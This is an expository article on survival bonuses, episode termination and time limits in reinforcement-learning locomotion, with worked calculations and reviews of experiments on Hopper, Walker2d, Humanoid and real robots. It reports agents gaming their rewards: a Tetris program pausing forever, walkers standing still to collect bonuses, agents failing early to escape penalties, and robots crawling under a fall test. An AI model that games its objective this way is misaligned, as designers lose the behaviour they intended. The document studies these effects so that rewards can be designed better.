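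In Tetris, the player fits falling blocks together and loses when the pile reaches the top of the screen. Murphy's program let the blocks pile up, paused the game when it was about to lose, and never resumed. A reader comment under Hackaday's *Teaching a computer to play Mario seemingly through voodoo* (2013) quotes Murphy's caption about the pause. Cracked's *Tetris* gives the same account and describes the program as giving up.

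In terms of the four cases, the program did the opposite of giving up. The game could end early only in failure, and the program put that ending off indefinitely without playing well.

The likely reason is that losing would have lowered some of the values the program was trying to raise, while pausing kept them unchanged. Murphy's plots for Super Mario Bros. show a similar drop, as many of the measures he derived fall back to zero when Mario enters the second level. The incentive resembles the one in CartPole's failure-only setting, where ordinary steps earn 0 and failure earns −1. If CartPole had a pause button, an agent could get the best possible score by pressing it on the first step.

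A survival bonus would not have helped, because if the program had earned a point for every frame before it lost, it could have paused the game and kept earning points forever. To make playing worthwhile, the designer would have to stop the bonus during a pause or remove the pause button.

Randløv and Alstrøm's circling bicycle rider also had no survival bonus. Each circle gave it a positive total reward, which worked much like a positive reward per step in a task that ends when the agent succeeds. A reward function can therefore cause stalling without an added constant if the agent can find a loop with a positive total reward.

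Neither system failed on purpose. The agent in Russell and Norvig's grid does fail on purpose when it heads for the −1 exit, but its policy was calculated rather than learned, so it is weaker evidence that trained agents behave this way.

### Conditions for the intended behaviour

A survival bonus gives the agent an incentive to stay up and also make progress if four conditions hold:

1. Failure is the only early ending. If reaching a goal also ends the episode, the agent may stall, unless the goal pays more than the bonuses it would give up by entering.
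2. The total reward per step is positive for acceptable behaviour. A positive bonus isn't enough by itself, because effort and contact costs can exceed it.
3. Progress still pays after allowing for the added risk of a fall. The extra forward reward per step has to be greater than the extra chance of falling multiplied by the value of the lost bonuses.
4. The agent's horizon reaches the fall. An action that causes a fall many steps later has to lower the return enough for the agent to avoid it.

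The third condition is hard for Humanoid to meet. At γ = 0.99, a fall loses it 500 points in future bonuses, while walking at 1 metre per second earns 1.25 points per time step. If Humanoid can stand still safely, and ignoring effort penalties, walking is better only if it falls less than once every 400 time steps on average, or about six seconds of simulated time. For Hopper, whose bonus is 1, moving at the same speed is better than standing if it falls less than once every 100 time steps.

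For the fourth condition, suppose a humanoid can lunge forward for an extra 3 points but will fall 30 steps later, just under half a second of simulated time. At γ = 0.99, the lost bonuses are worth about 370 points at the moment of the lunge, so the agent has a strong reason not to lunge. At γ = 0.9, they are worth only about 2.1 points, which is less than the 3 points gained, so the agent does better to lunge if the bonuses are all it loses by falling.

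Raising γ helps with the fourth condition but makes the third harder to meet. At γ = 0.999, a humanoid that falls loses 5,000 points in bonuses, so walking at 1 metre per second earns more than standing safely only if the humanoid falls less than once in 4,000 steps, which is four times the length of a full episode. Cutting the bonus from 5 to 0.5 would bring the loss back down to 500 points and keep the longer horizon.

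## Falls, time limits and how learning algorithms record an ending

The calculations so far assume that the agent knows the value of every state. A learning agent has to estimate those values from experience, and a fall lowers its estimates only because the program sets the value of future rewards to zero when the episode ends.

### The zero at the fall

Most algorithms for walking tasks learn by bootstrapping, which means that they build the estimate for one state from the estimate for the next. After each step, the program computes

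target = r + γ × (estimated value of the next state)

and moves its estimate for the state it has just left toward this target. If the step ends in a fall, the program sets the second term to zero, because the agent can earn nothing afterwards.

Suppose a walker earns only a bonus of 1 per step, with γ = 0.99. It has stayed up for so long that its value estimate for every pose is 100, the discounted return from never falling. It then stumbles through three new poses and falls. The table works backwards from the fall. For simplicity, each update replaces the old estimate entirely with its target.

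| Pose | Reward | Estimate for the next state | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last before the fall | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second to last | 1 | 1 | 1 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99 |
| Third to last | 1 | 1.99 | 1 + 0.99 × 1.99 = 2.97 |

Suppose that one step earlier the walker could either have caught itself or begun to stumble. Both moves earn 1 point immediately, but the target for catching itself is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, while the target for stumbling is 1 + 0.99 × 2.97 = 3.94. The agent therefore learns to catch itself four steps before the fall.

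Real algorithms learn this more slowly because they move each estimate only part of the way to its target. A program that updates the poses in the order they occurred also changes only the last pose's estimate after the first fall. The estimate for the second-to-last pose doesn't change until another fall.

If the program didn't set the value after a fall to zero, the incentive to stay upright could vanish. The program would need an estimate for the fallen state, which it never trains because no step starts there. If that estimate happened to equal the one for the pose just before the fall, both would settle at the solution of v = 1 + 0.99v, which is 100, and falling would have the same estimated value as continuing to walk.

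### A time limit recorded as a fall

Truncation, such as the 1,000-step limit, needs a different target. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), the paper that describes the software library, calls truncation a "rather arbitrary cutoff". The agent could have continued to collect reward, so the target should include the estimated value of the final state. If a program sets that value to zero, a healthy pose gets a target of 1 when it should get 100.

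The agent usually can't see the clock, so a pose at step 1,000 looks the same as one at step 400, and the two targets get averaged together. In a simple model where the walker never falls and all its upright poses look alike, one step in every T has the wrong target. The estimate then solves

v = 1 + γ(1 − 1/T)v

With a 1,000-step limit and γ = 0.99, the estimate is 91 instead of 100. With a 300-step limit and the same γ, it is 75. With a 1,000-step limit and γ = 0.999, it is 500 instead of 1,000, so the mistake halves the apparent loss from a fall.

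In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) measured the damage with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. They trained standard PPO on 19 simulated control tasks, with 10 random seeds per task, and compared it with a version that could see the remaining time. At γ = 0.99, standard PPO often performed about as well at first and then levelled off, as on Walker2d and Humanoid. Pardo and colleagues attribute the levelling off to the agents' progress, because an agent that walks better reaches the time limit more often and so produces more contradictory targets. At γ = 1, standard PPO often diverged drastically.

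### Showing the agent the clock

The right fix depends on whether the time limit is part of the task. If the task lasts a fixed number of steps, the value of zero at the end is correct, and the agent only lacks information about how much time is left. Pardo and colleagues add this to the agent's input as a number between −1 and 1.

Their smallest example has two states. In the first, the agent can stay for 0 points or jump to the second for 1 point, but it then loses 1 point for every later step there. The best plan is to wait until the last step and then jump. An agent that can't observe the time remaining can never learn this, and its best policy is to stay in the first state for the whole episode.

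Another example puts a car behind a slow queue, nine places from its exit. Staying in the queue has a 50 per cent chance of moving it up one place. Overtaking has an 80 per cent chance, but also a 10 per cent chance of a crash that ends the episode. When PPO was given the time remaining as an input, it learned to adapt its overtaking to the time and distance left. Without that input, it settled on a fixed mixture of the two actions that varied with the random seed.

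A survival bonus also matters less near a time limit that the agent can observe. With five steps left, a bonus of 1 per step is worth at most 4.9 points at γ = 0.99, so a fall loses little. On Hopper with a 300-step limit, the agent that observed the time remaining hopped normally, then dived forward just before time ran out to gain a little more distance. Pardo and colleagues call this a "photo finish". The agent that didn't observe the time remaining never learned to dive, and at γ = 1 it stayed in place and collected its survival bonus.

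### Bootstrapping through the limit

Lunging forward just before time runs out is useless for a robot that should keep walking. In such a task, the time limit serves only to restart the robot often enough during training to give it varied experience. Pardo and colleagues therefore keep the estimated value of the next state in the learning target when time runs out, and set it to zero only when the task itself ends the episode, as with a fall.

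They compared this remedy with the other two methods on a small grid, using the same learning algorithm for all three. The agent receives 50 points at one corner and 20 at the opposite corner. It loses 1 point for each move and nothing for staying still, and an episode lasts at most three steps.

- The standard agent always headed for the nearest goal, even when it had too little time to get there.
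- The agent that could see the clock went to the nearest goal if it had time and otherwise stayed where it was.
- The agent that bootstrapped through the limit learned to go for the most rewarding goal, as it should if time is unlimited.

In experiments on Hopper and Walker2d, PPO agents trained on 300-step episodes were tested on episodes of up to a million steps. Agents that bootstrapped through the time limit clearly outperformed standard PPO, including a version trained with the usual 1,000-step limit. Short training episodes don't have to produce a short-sighted agent, since even with episodes of only 200 steps, the hopper learned to keep going for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

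The mistake also makes old data misleading. Many algorithms store past steps in a buffer and reuse them, but where time ran out depends on how the agent was behaving when it recorded those steps. Pardo and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which larger buffers had badly slowed learning, on a grid with a penalty of 1 per step and a 200-step limit. When the agent bootstrapped through the limit, it learned much faster and buffer size made almost no difference. Because the rewards in this grid are negative, a false ending leaves out future losses and makes the states where time ran out look too good, the opposite of the walker's error.

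Bootstrapping through the time limit works only if the value estimate for the final state is reliable, so the agent needs enough experience of such states. Pardo and colleagues therefore recommend varied starting positions. They also extend the method to any early ending that the task itself didn't cause, which would include an operator stopping the robot.

Reda and colleagues tested the same change with TD3, an algorithm that learns from stored experience, in another physics simulator. They ran each experiment with 10 seeds and a 1,000-step limit. Performance improved significantly, with the largest gains for Ant and HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. HalfCheetah has no failure condition, so the time limit causes all its endings, and a program that treats time limits as failures records every one incorrectly. Ant can fail, but it reaches the limit more readily than the less stable bodies.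 Because both PPO and TD3 improved, the benefit is unlikely to be specific to one algorithm.

### Two signals instead of one

For years the software made this mistake easy. Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, returned a single signal called "done" at the end of an episode, whatever the cause. It recorded time limits in a separate field that many users didn't know about. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that only one of the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" in July 2022 handled time limits correctly (DQN is a form of Q-learning with a neural network).

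Since version 0.26, the software has returned two signals, "terminated" and "truncated". The program should restart the body if either is true, but set the second term of the target to zero only if "terminated" is true:

target = r + γ × (1 − terminated) × (estimated value of the next state)

The developers considered less disruptive designs, such as a "done" signal with extra information hidden inside it. They rejected that one because old programs would have kept running without using the extra information. Programmers can still merge the two signals back into "done" with one line of code, which restores the error.

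The designer of a task chooses whether an ending counts as termination or truncation. Towers and colleagues give the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish counts as termination, the car can cross the line at a speed that would make it crash a moment later. If it counts as truncation, the agent learns to drive as though the race continued, which is safer but loses some reward before the line.

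It is less clear whether crossing a physical boundary should count as termination or truncation. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* lists a robot going out of bounds as an example of truncation, yet CartPole terminates when the cart moves too far from the centre. If CartPole recorded this as truncation and the learning algorithm bootstrapped from the final state, the estimated return would still include future reward after the cart left the track, so the agent would have little reason to stay on it.

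### Subtracting the average reward

A program can record every ending correctly and still change the survival incentive by adjusting the rewards. Programmers often rescale rewards because neural networks train better on numbers of moderate size. Dividing every reward by 10 doesn't affect which policy is best, but subtracting the average reward from each one can.

In a 2017 talk, John Schulman, one of PPO's developers, advised scaling rewards but not shifting them because a shift affects the agent's "will to live", according to *DeepRLHacks*, a listener's notes on the talk. The algebra supports this advice, since subtracting m from every reward turns a bonus of b into b − m and changes the implied penalty for failure to (b − m)/(1 − γ).

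In CartPole every reward is 1, so subtracting the average reward leaves 0 at every step, and the agent has no reason to keep the pole up. For a hopper moving at 1 metre per second, the average reward is about 2, half of it from the bonus. After the subtraction, standing still earns −1 per step, or a discounted total of −100 at γ = 0.99, so falling over at once is better. An untrained Ant averages about −0.3 per step, so subtracting its average would add about 0.3 to each reward and strengthen the bonus. The average also changes as the agent learns, so the incentive can change during training while the task's reward function stays the same.

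In tasks that never end, subtracting the average reward is safe and often very useful. In *Reward Centering*, Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) tested it on a task in which the agent accepts or rejects jobs for a group of servers. At γ = 0.99, the values Q-learning had to represent shrank from about 268 to 0.42. Adding a constant between −8 and 8 to all rewards substantially changed ordinary Q-learning's performance but had little effect on the version that subtracted the average. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* reports that the method produced average gains in reward per step of about 9 to 158 per cent in its MuJoCo tests.

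Naik and colleagues warn that the method doesn't carry over directly to tasks with endings. In a grid where the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, every reward would become zero, and faster routes would no longer score higher than slower ones. The closest safe counterpart they find is the baseline that some algorithms subtract from the return after adding up the rewards. With this baseline, a long episode in CartPole still scores higher than a short one.

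The way a designer writes the reward can also shift it by a constant. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) study a simulated humanoid with 90 muscles and an effort cost f. The reward is 1 − f, which turns the cost into a positive number. They prove that the 1 also acts as a survival incentive, because adding a constant to the reward adds that constant times a probability of survival.

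The earlier formula for the bonus gives the same result. Multiplying B by 1 − γ gives b(1 − γ^T). If γ is again the probability that no outside event stops the agent at a given step, then 1 − γ^T is the probability that such an event stops it before it falls on step T.

### Entropy as a payment for each step

Some algorithms add a per-step reward of their own. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices among the available actions, and rewarding it stops the agent from settling on one action too early. *Soft Actor-Critic*, or SAC, is a common algorithm of this kind. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, the agent maximises the discounted sum of

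r + αH

where H is the policy's entropy in the current state and α sets its weight. If CartPole's agent pushes left and right with equal probability, H is about 0.69. With α = 0.2, it earns an extra 0.14 points on every step until the episode ends. At γ = 0.99, that is equivalent to a penalty of about 14 points for ending it.

*Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (2022) shows that the entropy reward can cause stalling. In one test, the agent had to reach the terminal state of a simple chain within 50 steps. With α fixed, SAC made little progress because ending the episode would have cut off its entropy rewards, and its value estimates kept rising. In another, a two-legged robot did the splits, which prolonged its episodes and so increased its entropy reward. The paper notes that any reward added to encourage exploration could likewise inflate returns when episodes can end.

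Entropy can also be negative when actions are continuous, and it then discourages survival. Its sign depends partly on the units. Each of Humanoid's 17 torques ranges from −0.4 to 0.4, and a policy that chooses uniformly from that range has a total entropy of 17 × ln 0.8, or −3.8. If the program rescales the torques to between −1 and 1, the same behaviour has an entropy of 17 × ln 2, or 11.8. With α = 0.2, rescaling turns a penalty of 0.76 points per step into a reward of 2.36, which is almost half of Humanoid's survival bonus.

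Other algorithms penalize the agent for departing from a reference policy. If the reference chooses uniformly among n actions, the penalty is α(ln n − H), where H is the entropy of the agent's policy, so it differs from the entropy reward only by a constant α ln n subtracted at each step. In an endless task, the constant doesn't affect which policy is best. Milosevic and colleagues show that when failure ends the task, the constant's total effect depends on the policy, and they give a counterexample in which dropping it changes the best policy. One of their two algorithms keeps applying the penalty after a failure, so the agent can't escape it by failing.

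PPO, by contrast, usually adds the entropy term directly to the quantity it optimises and leaves it out of the value estimates, so an action earns no credit for the entropy of later steps. Episode length can still matter. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) examines language models that write long chains of reasoning and are trained with an entropy term on every token, or piece of text. It finds that the misdirected part of the term's effect accumulates with the length of the text, so an entropy weight that is harmless for short answers can push exploration away from useful reasoning in long ones.

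## What experiments on simulated walkers show

A survival bonus usually comes with a rule that ends the episode at a fall, and the two can affect training in three ways. They can change which behaviour is best, such as by making standing better than running. They can give an agent useful feedback before it can walk, since staying up for 30 steps scores more than falling after 20. Ending the episode also keeps steps after the fall out of the training data. If a humanoid falls on its 40th step and the simulator runs on to step 1,000, 96 per cent of the recorded steps show it on the floor.

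Most experiments change more than one of these things at once. A higher score with the bonus therefore doesn't explain how the bonus helped.

### Three bonus sizes on one walker

In the most direct test of bonus size, Reda and colleagues (2020) trained Walker2D in the PyBullet simulator with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 points per step. They used the TD3 algorithm at γ = 0.99 and ran each setting with 10 random seeds. They tested every agent without the bonus, so standing still could not earn a good score.

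Agents trained with a bonus of 1, the simulator's default, clearly did best. Those trained without a bonus fell forward, while those trained with a bonus of 5 balanced but never took a step.

The result without a bonus probably reflects a failure to learn. Walking still earned more total reward than falling, because a walker collects forward reward for much longer. But falling forward also moves the body in the right direction and earns reward immediately, while a first step helps only if the walker gets a leg under itself in time. A bonus of 1 adds a point for every extra time step upright, so it also rewards clumsy attempts between falling and walking. Reda and colleagues also conclude that a basic gait is too hard to discover without the bonus.

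The result with a bonus of 5 has two possible explanations. Standing may have been the best behaviour, as it was for the robot with three gaits once the bonus was large enough. Or walking may have been better, but only for an agent that had already learned to do it well.

By the same calculation as for Humanoid, if walking earns 1 point per step more than standing, it is the better choice only for a walker that falls less than once in 500 steps. A beginner falls far more often, so its first attempts at walking score worse than standing even if skilled walking would score better. Reda and colleagues call standing still a local optimum, a behaviour that is better than any small variation on it but not the best overall. They don't report how often a good walker fell, which would help confirm this. Another test would be to take an agent that already walks well and train it further with a bonus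 of 5. If it stopped walking, standing would probably be the better behaviour under that reward.

The experiment shows that the bonus can be too small or too large for the same body. It covers only one body, one algorithm and three bonus values, so it doesn't identify the best bonus or show that 1 is a good value for other bodies or algorithms.

### How joint-angle control makes standing easier

A separate experiment in the same paper supports the idea of a local optimum. Instead of having the agent choose a torque for each joint, Reda and colleagues let it choose a target angle, which a simple controller then turns into a torque:

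torque = k₁ × (target angle − current angle) − k₂ × (speed of the joint)

The constants k₁ and k₂ set how hard the controller pulls toward the target and how strongly it damps the movement. With this controller, the agent can stay standing by outputting the same angles at every step, because the controller makes the small corrections. An agent that outputs torques has to make those corrections itself.

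Agents that chose joint angles often learned faster at first, but they were more likely to get stuck standing still and collecting the survival bonus. The problem was worst in Walker2D. The bonus was no larger than before, but standing had become easier to learn, so the size of the bonus alone can't explain why these agents got stuck.

The remedy also left the reward unchanged. Reda and colleagues first started episodes from a wider range of joint positions, where one fixed set of angles is less likely to keep the body up. Once the agent had a basic gait, they returned to the usual starting pose. Training only from varied poses would have made the task much harder. In their torque-control tests, Walker2D's return fell from about 2,459 with the usual start to 585 when its joints could start anywhere in their range.

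### Random search and the standing humanoid

Mania, Guy and Recht had already encountered the standing problem in 2018 with a very different learning method, random search. The method tests each change to the policy's weights by running one episode with the change added and one with it subtracted, then moves the weights toward the changes that scored better. The policy is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state.

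Mania and colleagues found that, with the standard rewards, the search produced policies that stood still for 1,000 steps. They argue that this happens because the survival bonus discourages policies that fall early, and the search has to pass through such policies to discover walking.

A rough calculation for Humanoid, ignoring the penalties for effort and contact, shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the current policy stands still, and a random change makes the body move forward at 1 metre per second for 100 steps and then fall.

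| | Standing for 1,000 steps | Moving for 100 steps, then falling |
|---|---|---|
| With a bonus of 5 | 5,000 | 625 |
| Without a bonus | 0 | 125 |

The survival bonus makes a stumble score very poorly, even though without the bonus it would count as an improvement that the search could build on. Some versions of the method also discard the changes with the lowest scores, so with the bonus they would discard stumbles first.

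Mania and colleagues therefore subtracted the bonus from the reward during training and restored it only for testing. Walkers still had an incentive to stay up, because a fall ended the episode and with it any further forward reward. A humanoid moving at 1 metre per second that falls on step 100 of 1,000 loses about 1,125 points of forward reward.

With the bonus removed, the method worked on all the standard walking tasks. In a larger test with 100 random seeds, about 70 per cent of runs succeeded on each task except Walker2d, where only 20 per cent did. Some humanoids hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl. The paper includes no matching runs with the bonus left in. It therefore provides good evidence that random search can work without the bonus, but only a passing mention of how often the bonus led to standing.

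### Why the two results differ

Reda and colleagues' walker needed a bonus, while Mania and colleagues had to remove it. To explain the difference, Mania and colleagues suggest that designers may have added the bonus to help train stochastic policies, which choose their actions partly at random. Such a policy keeps trying small movements even when its average action would hold the body still, whereas a deterministic policy can settle into not moving at all.

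TD3 only partly fits this account. Its policy is deterministic, but it adds random noise to the actions during training, so the walker keeps moving. That may be why the walker didn't get stuck standing with a bonus of 1. But the noise wasn't enough to get it stepping with a bonus of 5, and didn't reliably prevent standing when the agent controlled joint angles.

Discounting may also matter. Random search adds up reward over the whole episode without discounting, so with a bonus of 1 per step, a fall early in a 1,000-step episode loses almost 1,000 points. For TD3 at γ = 0.99, the same fall loses at most about 100. The default bonus on Walker2d therefore weighed up to ten times as much in random search, though neither paper tests whether this caused the difference.

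TD3 also learns from individual steps, so it can learn that a movement was useful even if the walker fell soon afterwards, while random search has only the total reward for the episode. The experiments used different simulators too. A fair comparison would run both methods on the same body, with and without the bonus, and vary the discount factor separately.

### What a benchmark score includes

The humanoid's survival bonus also makes scores misleading, because standing still for a full episode earns almost 5,000 points. Falling forward at the very end can lift the score slightly above 5,000.

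Researchers often compare algorithms by how many episodes they need to reach a set score. Mania and colleagues point to two earlier papers that used thresholds of 2,500 and 5,280 points for Humanoid, and argue that neither is a meaningful test of walking. An agent can reach 2,500 by standing for half an episode. Ignoring penalties for effort and contact, it can reach 5,280 by staying up for all 1,000 steps and averaging about 0.22 metres per second, which is less than three and a half metres in 15 seconds.

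They used a threshold of 6,000 instead, which requires an average speed of about 0.8 metres per second. Their best humanoid policies averaged over 11,500 points, and at most 5,000 of those could come from the bonus, so these agents were clearly doing much more than standing.

The problem is smaller for the other bodies. The table shows how much of each threshold in Mania and colleagues' comparison an agent could earn from the survival bonus alone.

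| Body | Score threshold | Largest possible bonus total | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,120 | 1,000 | 32% |
| Walker2d | 4,390 | 1,000 | 23% |
| Ant | 3,580 | 1,000 | 28% |
| Humanoid | 6,000 | 5,000 | 83% |

Even at 6,000 points, most of a humanoid's score can come from staying upright, so a 10 per cent gain in total score can mean a much larger improvement in walking. If one agent scores 6,000 and another 6,600, both without falling, each gets 5,000 points from the survival bonus, and the second earns 60 per cent more from everything else. Testing without the bonus, as Reda and colleagues did, avoids this problem. Reporting distance covered and number of falls would also make results easier to interpret.

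### When falling becomes a way out

Both experiments reward moving forward. Many controllers instead learn from penalties for things like leaning or using force, and the agent may then gain by failing early.

Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes*, show this with a pendulum that has to balance upright. Their controller has a single adjustable number θ and applies the torque

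τ = θα

where α is the angle from upright in radians. The cost of each step is α² + τ², and the controller should keep the total as low as possible. With only one number to choose, they could plot the average cost for every value of θ over 10 starting angles.

Near the upright position, gravity pushes the pendulum over with a strength of about 0.098α, so the controller needs a θ slightly below −0.098 to hold it up. The plot shows the lowest cost at about −0.1. It also shows a false optimum near zero, where the controller lets the pendulum hang down and avoids the penalty for torque.

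Hämäläinen and colleagues then ended the episode whenever the pendulum leaned more than 2 radians, or about 115 degrees. This removed the false optimum in which the pendulum hangs down, because it could no longer reach that position. But it created a new one at about θ = 0.5, where the controller pushes the pendulum in the direction it is already leaning. The pendulum falls sooner, which ends the episode and avoids all later costs.

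They found that adding a survival bonus removes this false optimum. So does replacing the costs with rewards that can't be negative:

reward = e^(−α²) + e^(−τ²)

The two remedies are closely related. For small x, e^(−x) is approximately 1 − x, so near the upright position this reward is about 2 − α² − τ². That is the original cost with its sign reversed, plus a survival bonus of 2.

The two rewards differ more as the walker leans further from upright. At a lean of 2 radians with no torque, a bonus of 2 minus the cost gives −2, so the agent would again gain by ending the episode. The exponential reward is still about 1.02, and it stays positive without needing a bonus larger than the worst cost.

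This protection can slow learning. In a related pendulum test, where the optimiser chose a whole sequence of torques directly, it progressed more slowly with the exponential rewards than with the costs, averaged over 10 runs. Hämäläinen and colleagues still suggest combining termination with non-negative rewards as a default, because the designer then doesn't have to tune a bonus or a termination penalty.

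For a simulated humanoid that learned to walk with PPO, ending the episode when any part other than the feet touched the ground made the relation between the policy's weights and its score smoother, with fewer false optima. This evidence is less complete than the pendulum plot because the humanoid's network has over two million weights. The plots show only flat slices through the possible combinations of weights, so they can easily miss false optima elsewhere.

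*Reactive Stepping for Humanoid Robots using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a balance controller for Atalante, a real exoskeleton that a person wears. The paper warns that termination works as intended only if the reward is always positive, because otherwise the agent tends to end its episodes deliberately. With positive rewards, the agent gives up some reward now to lower the risk of termination later. Atalante's episodes also end if the pelvis moves outside a set range, partly to avoid movements that would frighten the wearer or people nearby.

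### Changing termination and leaving the reward alone

In 2018, researchers isolated the effect of termination by switching it off and leaving the reward for each step unchanged. They used a simulated humanoid that learned to copy recorded human movements. At each step it earned between 0 and 1 point, depending on how closely it matched the recording, with no separate survival bonus.

In one version, the episode ended when the torso or head touched the ground. In the other, it always ran for 20 seconds. In both, training episodes started at random moments in the recording. The final tests ran without early termination and started from a fixed pose. The scores below are shares of the highest possible return.

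| Movement | Trained with termination | Trained without termination |
|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.791 | 0.379 |
| Sideflip | 0.823 | 0.355 |
| Spinning kick | 0.848 | 0.358 |
| Walk | 0.980 | 0.974 |

Termination more than doubled the score for the acrobatic movements but made almost no difference for walking. Without termination, the humanoid could fall over and still earn a good part of the imitation reward by copying the movements while lying on the ground, because joint positions made up 65 per cent of that reward. Most of these figures come from a single training run, although the researchers saw similar behaviour when they repeated the training.

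A well-executed backflip earns more than an imitation of one on the floor, with or without termination. Termination therefore probably didn't change which behaviour was best, but made the correct movement easier to find. It stopped the humanoid from earning points on the floor, and it kept those useless steps out of the training data. The researchers consider both explanations plausible. They compare training on the useless steps to training an image classifier on pictures that nearly all show the same thing.

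A third version of the experiment could separate termination's effect on incentives from its effect on the training data. The simulator would keep running after a fall, but the humanoid would receive no reward for the rest of the episode, even if it got up. Its incentives would be the same as with termination, but the data would still include its time on the floor. If the humanoid learned as well as it did with termination, the extra data would be harmless.

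Atanassov, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Skill Discovery*, found a similar effect on a simulated four-legged ANYmal. The robot received a random command at the start of an episode and earned up to 1 point per step for moving in a way that a second network could match to that command. No reward told it to walk. They compared four versions:

- With this reward alone and no termination, the robot fell down, rolled around a little and covered hardly any distance.
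- When the episode also ended if the body touched the ground, the robot learned to move around well.
- An added reward for keeping its hips and lower legs off the ground improved the policy further.
- The full method, which also rewarded smooth and efficient movement, was more stable and covered more distance per episode.

The second version isolates the effect of termination, the only thing it adds. Atanassov and colleagues explain that ANYmal can hardly move or get up after a fall, so an agent that learns to lie down rarely finds a better behavior. They mention that an earlier method with no reward for staying upright taught a simulated humanoid to roll, but ANYmal's shape prevents it from rolling.

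The reward here is always positive as well, so ending the episode at a fall makes staying up valuable even without a bonus. Both this experiment and the one with recorded movements show that a separate constant bonus isn't necessary if the ordinary reward is already positive, but neither tests termination without any survival incentive.

### When termination removes the data the agent needs

Ending episodes early can also prevent learning. *KungfuAthleteBot* (2026) shows this with a humanoid that has to copy a martial-arts movement and get up after a fall. To teach it to recover, the researchers started training episodes with the robot already on the ground. Under the usual termination rule, every episode lasted one step, so the robot had no chance to try getting up.

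The researchers next allowed the robot to stay down for 3 seconds, or 150 steps, before the episode ended. The robot used up this time without standing up or performing the 500-step movement, so episode length settled at about 150 steps.

Standing up would have earned the robot more reward by making the episode longer. But an episode with a half-successful attempt to stand ended at the same time as one with no attempt, so the robot got no feedback on partial progress. Similarly, in Walker2D without a bonus, walking would have earned more reward than falling, but the agent didn't discover how to walk.

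The full design also rewarded the robot for raising its body and turning it upright. With this design, the robot lasted all 500 steps, but training took about 16,000 rounds, compared with 2,500 for a robot that only had to copy the movement. Without the height reward, episodes lasted 300 to 400 steps and the robot didn't learn to get up. Removing only the orientation reward made training collapse after about 5,000 rounds. These results are all for a single movement.

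### Recent humanoid training

Designers still use a constant bonus for humanoids. *HuMBLE* (2026), a method that uses recordings of people to teach humanoids to move, adds one at every step to encourage longer episodes and to offset the penalties so that the total reward stays positive. Hämäläinen and colleagues recommended the same precaution for the pendulum. *HuMBLE* keeps the bonus when the robot later learns to follow commands.

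Supporting a robot early in training can partly replace a survival bonus, because it helps the untrained robot collect useful experience without adding a permanent reward for standing. *AGILE* (2026), a training system for humanoid robots, tested a virtual harness on a simulated Unitree G1 with five random seeds. The harness supports the robot at first and fades out over the first 2,000 rounds of training. With the harness, the robot got through an initial period of negative rewards faster, spent less time in unstable movement, and reached a higher final reward. The results also varied less between seeds.

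*AGILE* also compared two ways of discouraging failure on a task in which the Booster T1 humanoid has to stand up. One was a hand-tuned termination penalty, and the other used the learning program's own value estimates to set the consequence of termination. Over five seeds, the second method led to fewer failures and more consistent results, and the same setting worked across tasks. The comparison didn't include a survival bonus, but it suggests that a single fixed penalty for falling may work poorly when tasks differ a lot.

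Reda and colleagues' 2020 test of several bonus sizes is still the most direct evidence on bonus size here, because these newer experiments don't repeat it. However, the 2020 test used a much simpler body than those of current humanoid robots.

### Getting around the definition of a fall

The test for a fall sometimes misses postures that the designer would call a fall. For example, Gymnasium's Ant can lie on its back without ending the episode.

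In *Reference-Free Humanoid Skateboarding via Termination-Shaped Reinforcement Learning*, Soenessardien, Przystupa and Luck (2026) trained a simulated Booster K1 humanoid to keep one foot on a rolling board and push with the other. Their basic test counted a tilt of more than 50 degrees as a fall. Under that test, a robot can crouch or crawl in a split without being counted as fallen, as long as its trunk stays fairly upright.

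The episode therefore also ended when the trunk dropped below 0.40 metres, compared with 0.55 metres at the start. It ended too if the walker stood on the board with both feet, twisted away from it, let it roll off or moved the planted foot by more than 5 centimetres. These rules allow a much narrower range of skating behaviour than ending the episode only when the walker falls.

In three training runs, the robot learned to push the board forward at an average of 0.27 metres per second, and its episodes lasted about 499 of a possible 1,000 steps. Soenessardien and colleagues didn't remove the conditions for ending an episode one at a time, so the results don't show how much the height limit contributed or how often the robot would have crawled without it. The study is evidence that designers have to anticipate postures like crawling, but it didn't measure an agent learning to get around a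 fall detector.

Extra conditions for ending an episode can create incentives of their own. An episode also ends when the board travels more than 1.4 metres. Without discounting, the reward for moving the board a given distance is the same at any speed, but the rewards for good posture add up over time, so a slower robot can earn more before it reaches the limit. The average speed was near the bottom of the commanded range of 0.2 to 0.6 metres per second, which fits this explanation, but pushing a board is difficult and the robot may not have learned to go faster.

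## Other ways to make an agent avoid failure

A survival bonus is one way to make an agent avoid failure. The designer can also penalize failure, make every step's reward nonnegative, or limit how often the agent may fail. Some researchers drop the task reward and train for survival alone.

| Method | What the designer sets | Effect on the best policy | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival bonus | Points per step | Favours safer behaviour, more so at a higher γ | The agent stands still |
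| Termination penalty | Points lost at failure | Same as a bonus of matching size | Too small and the agent fails early, too large and it becomes timid |
| Rewards that are never negative | A formula that turns costs into rewards | The agent can't gain by failing | Bad and very bad behaviour score almost the same |
| Limit on failures | What counts as a violation, and how many to allow | The best policy within the limit | The agent explores too little, or the limit rules out the task |
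| Survival alone | The chance of surviving each step | The agent avoids risk and does nothing else on purpose | The agent learns no useful task |

### A single penalty for failing

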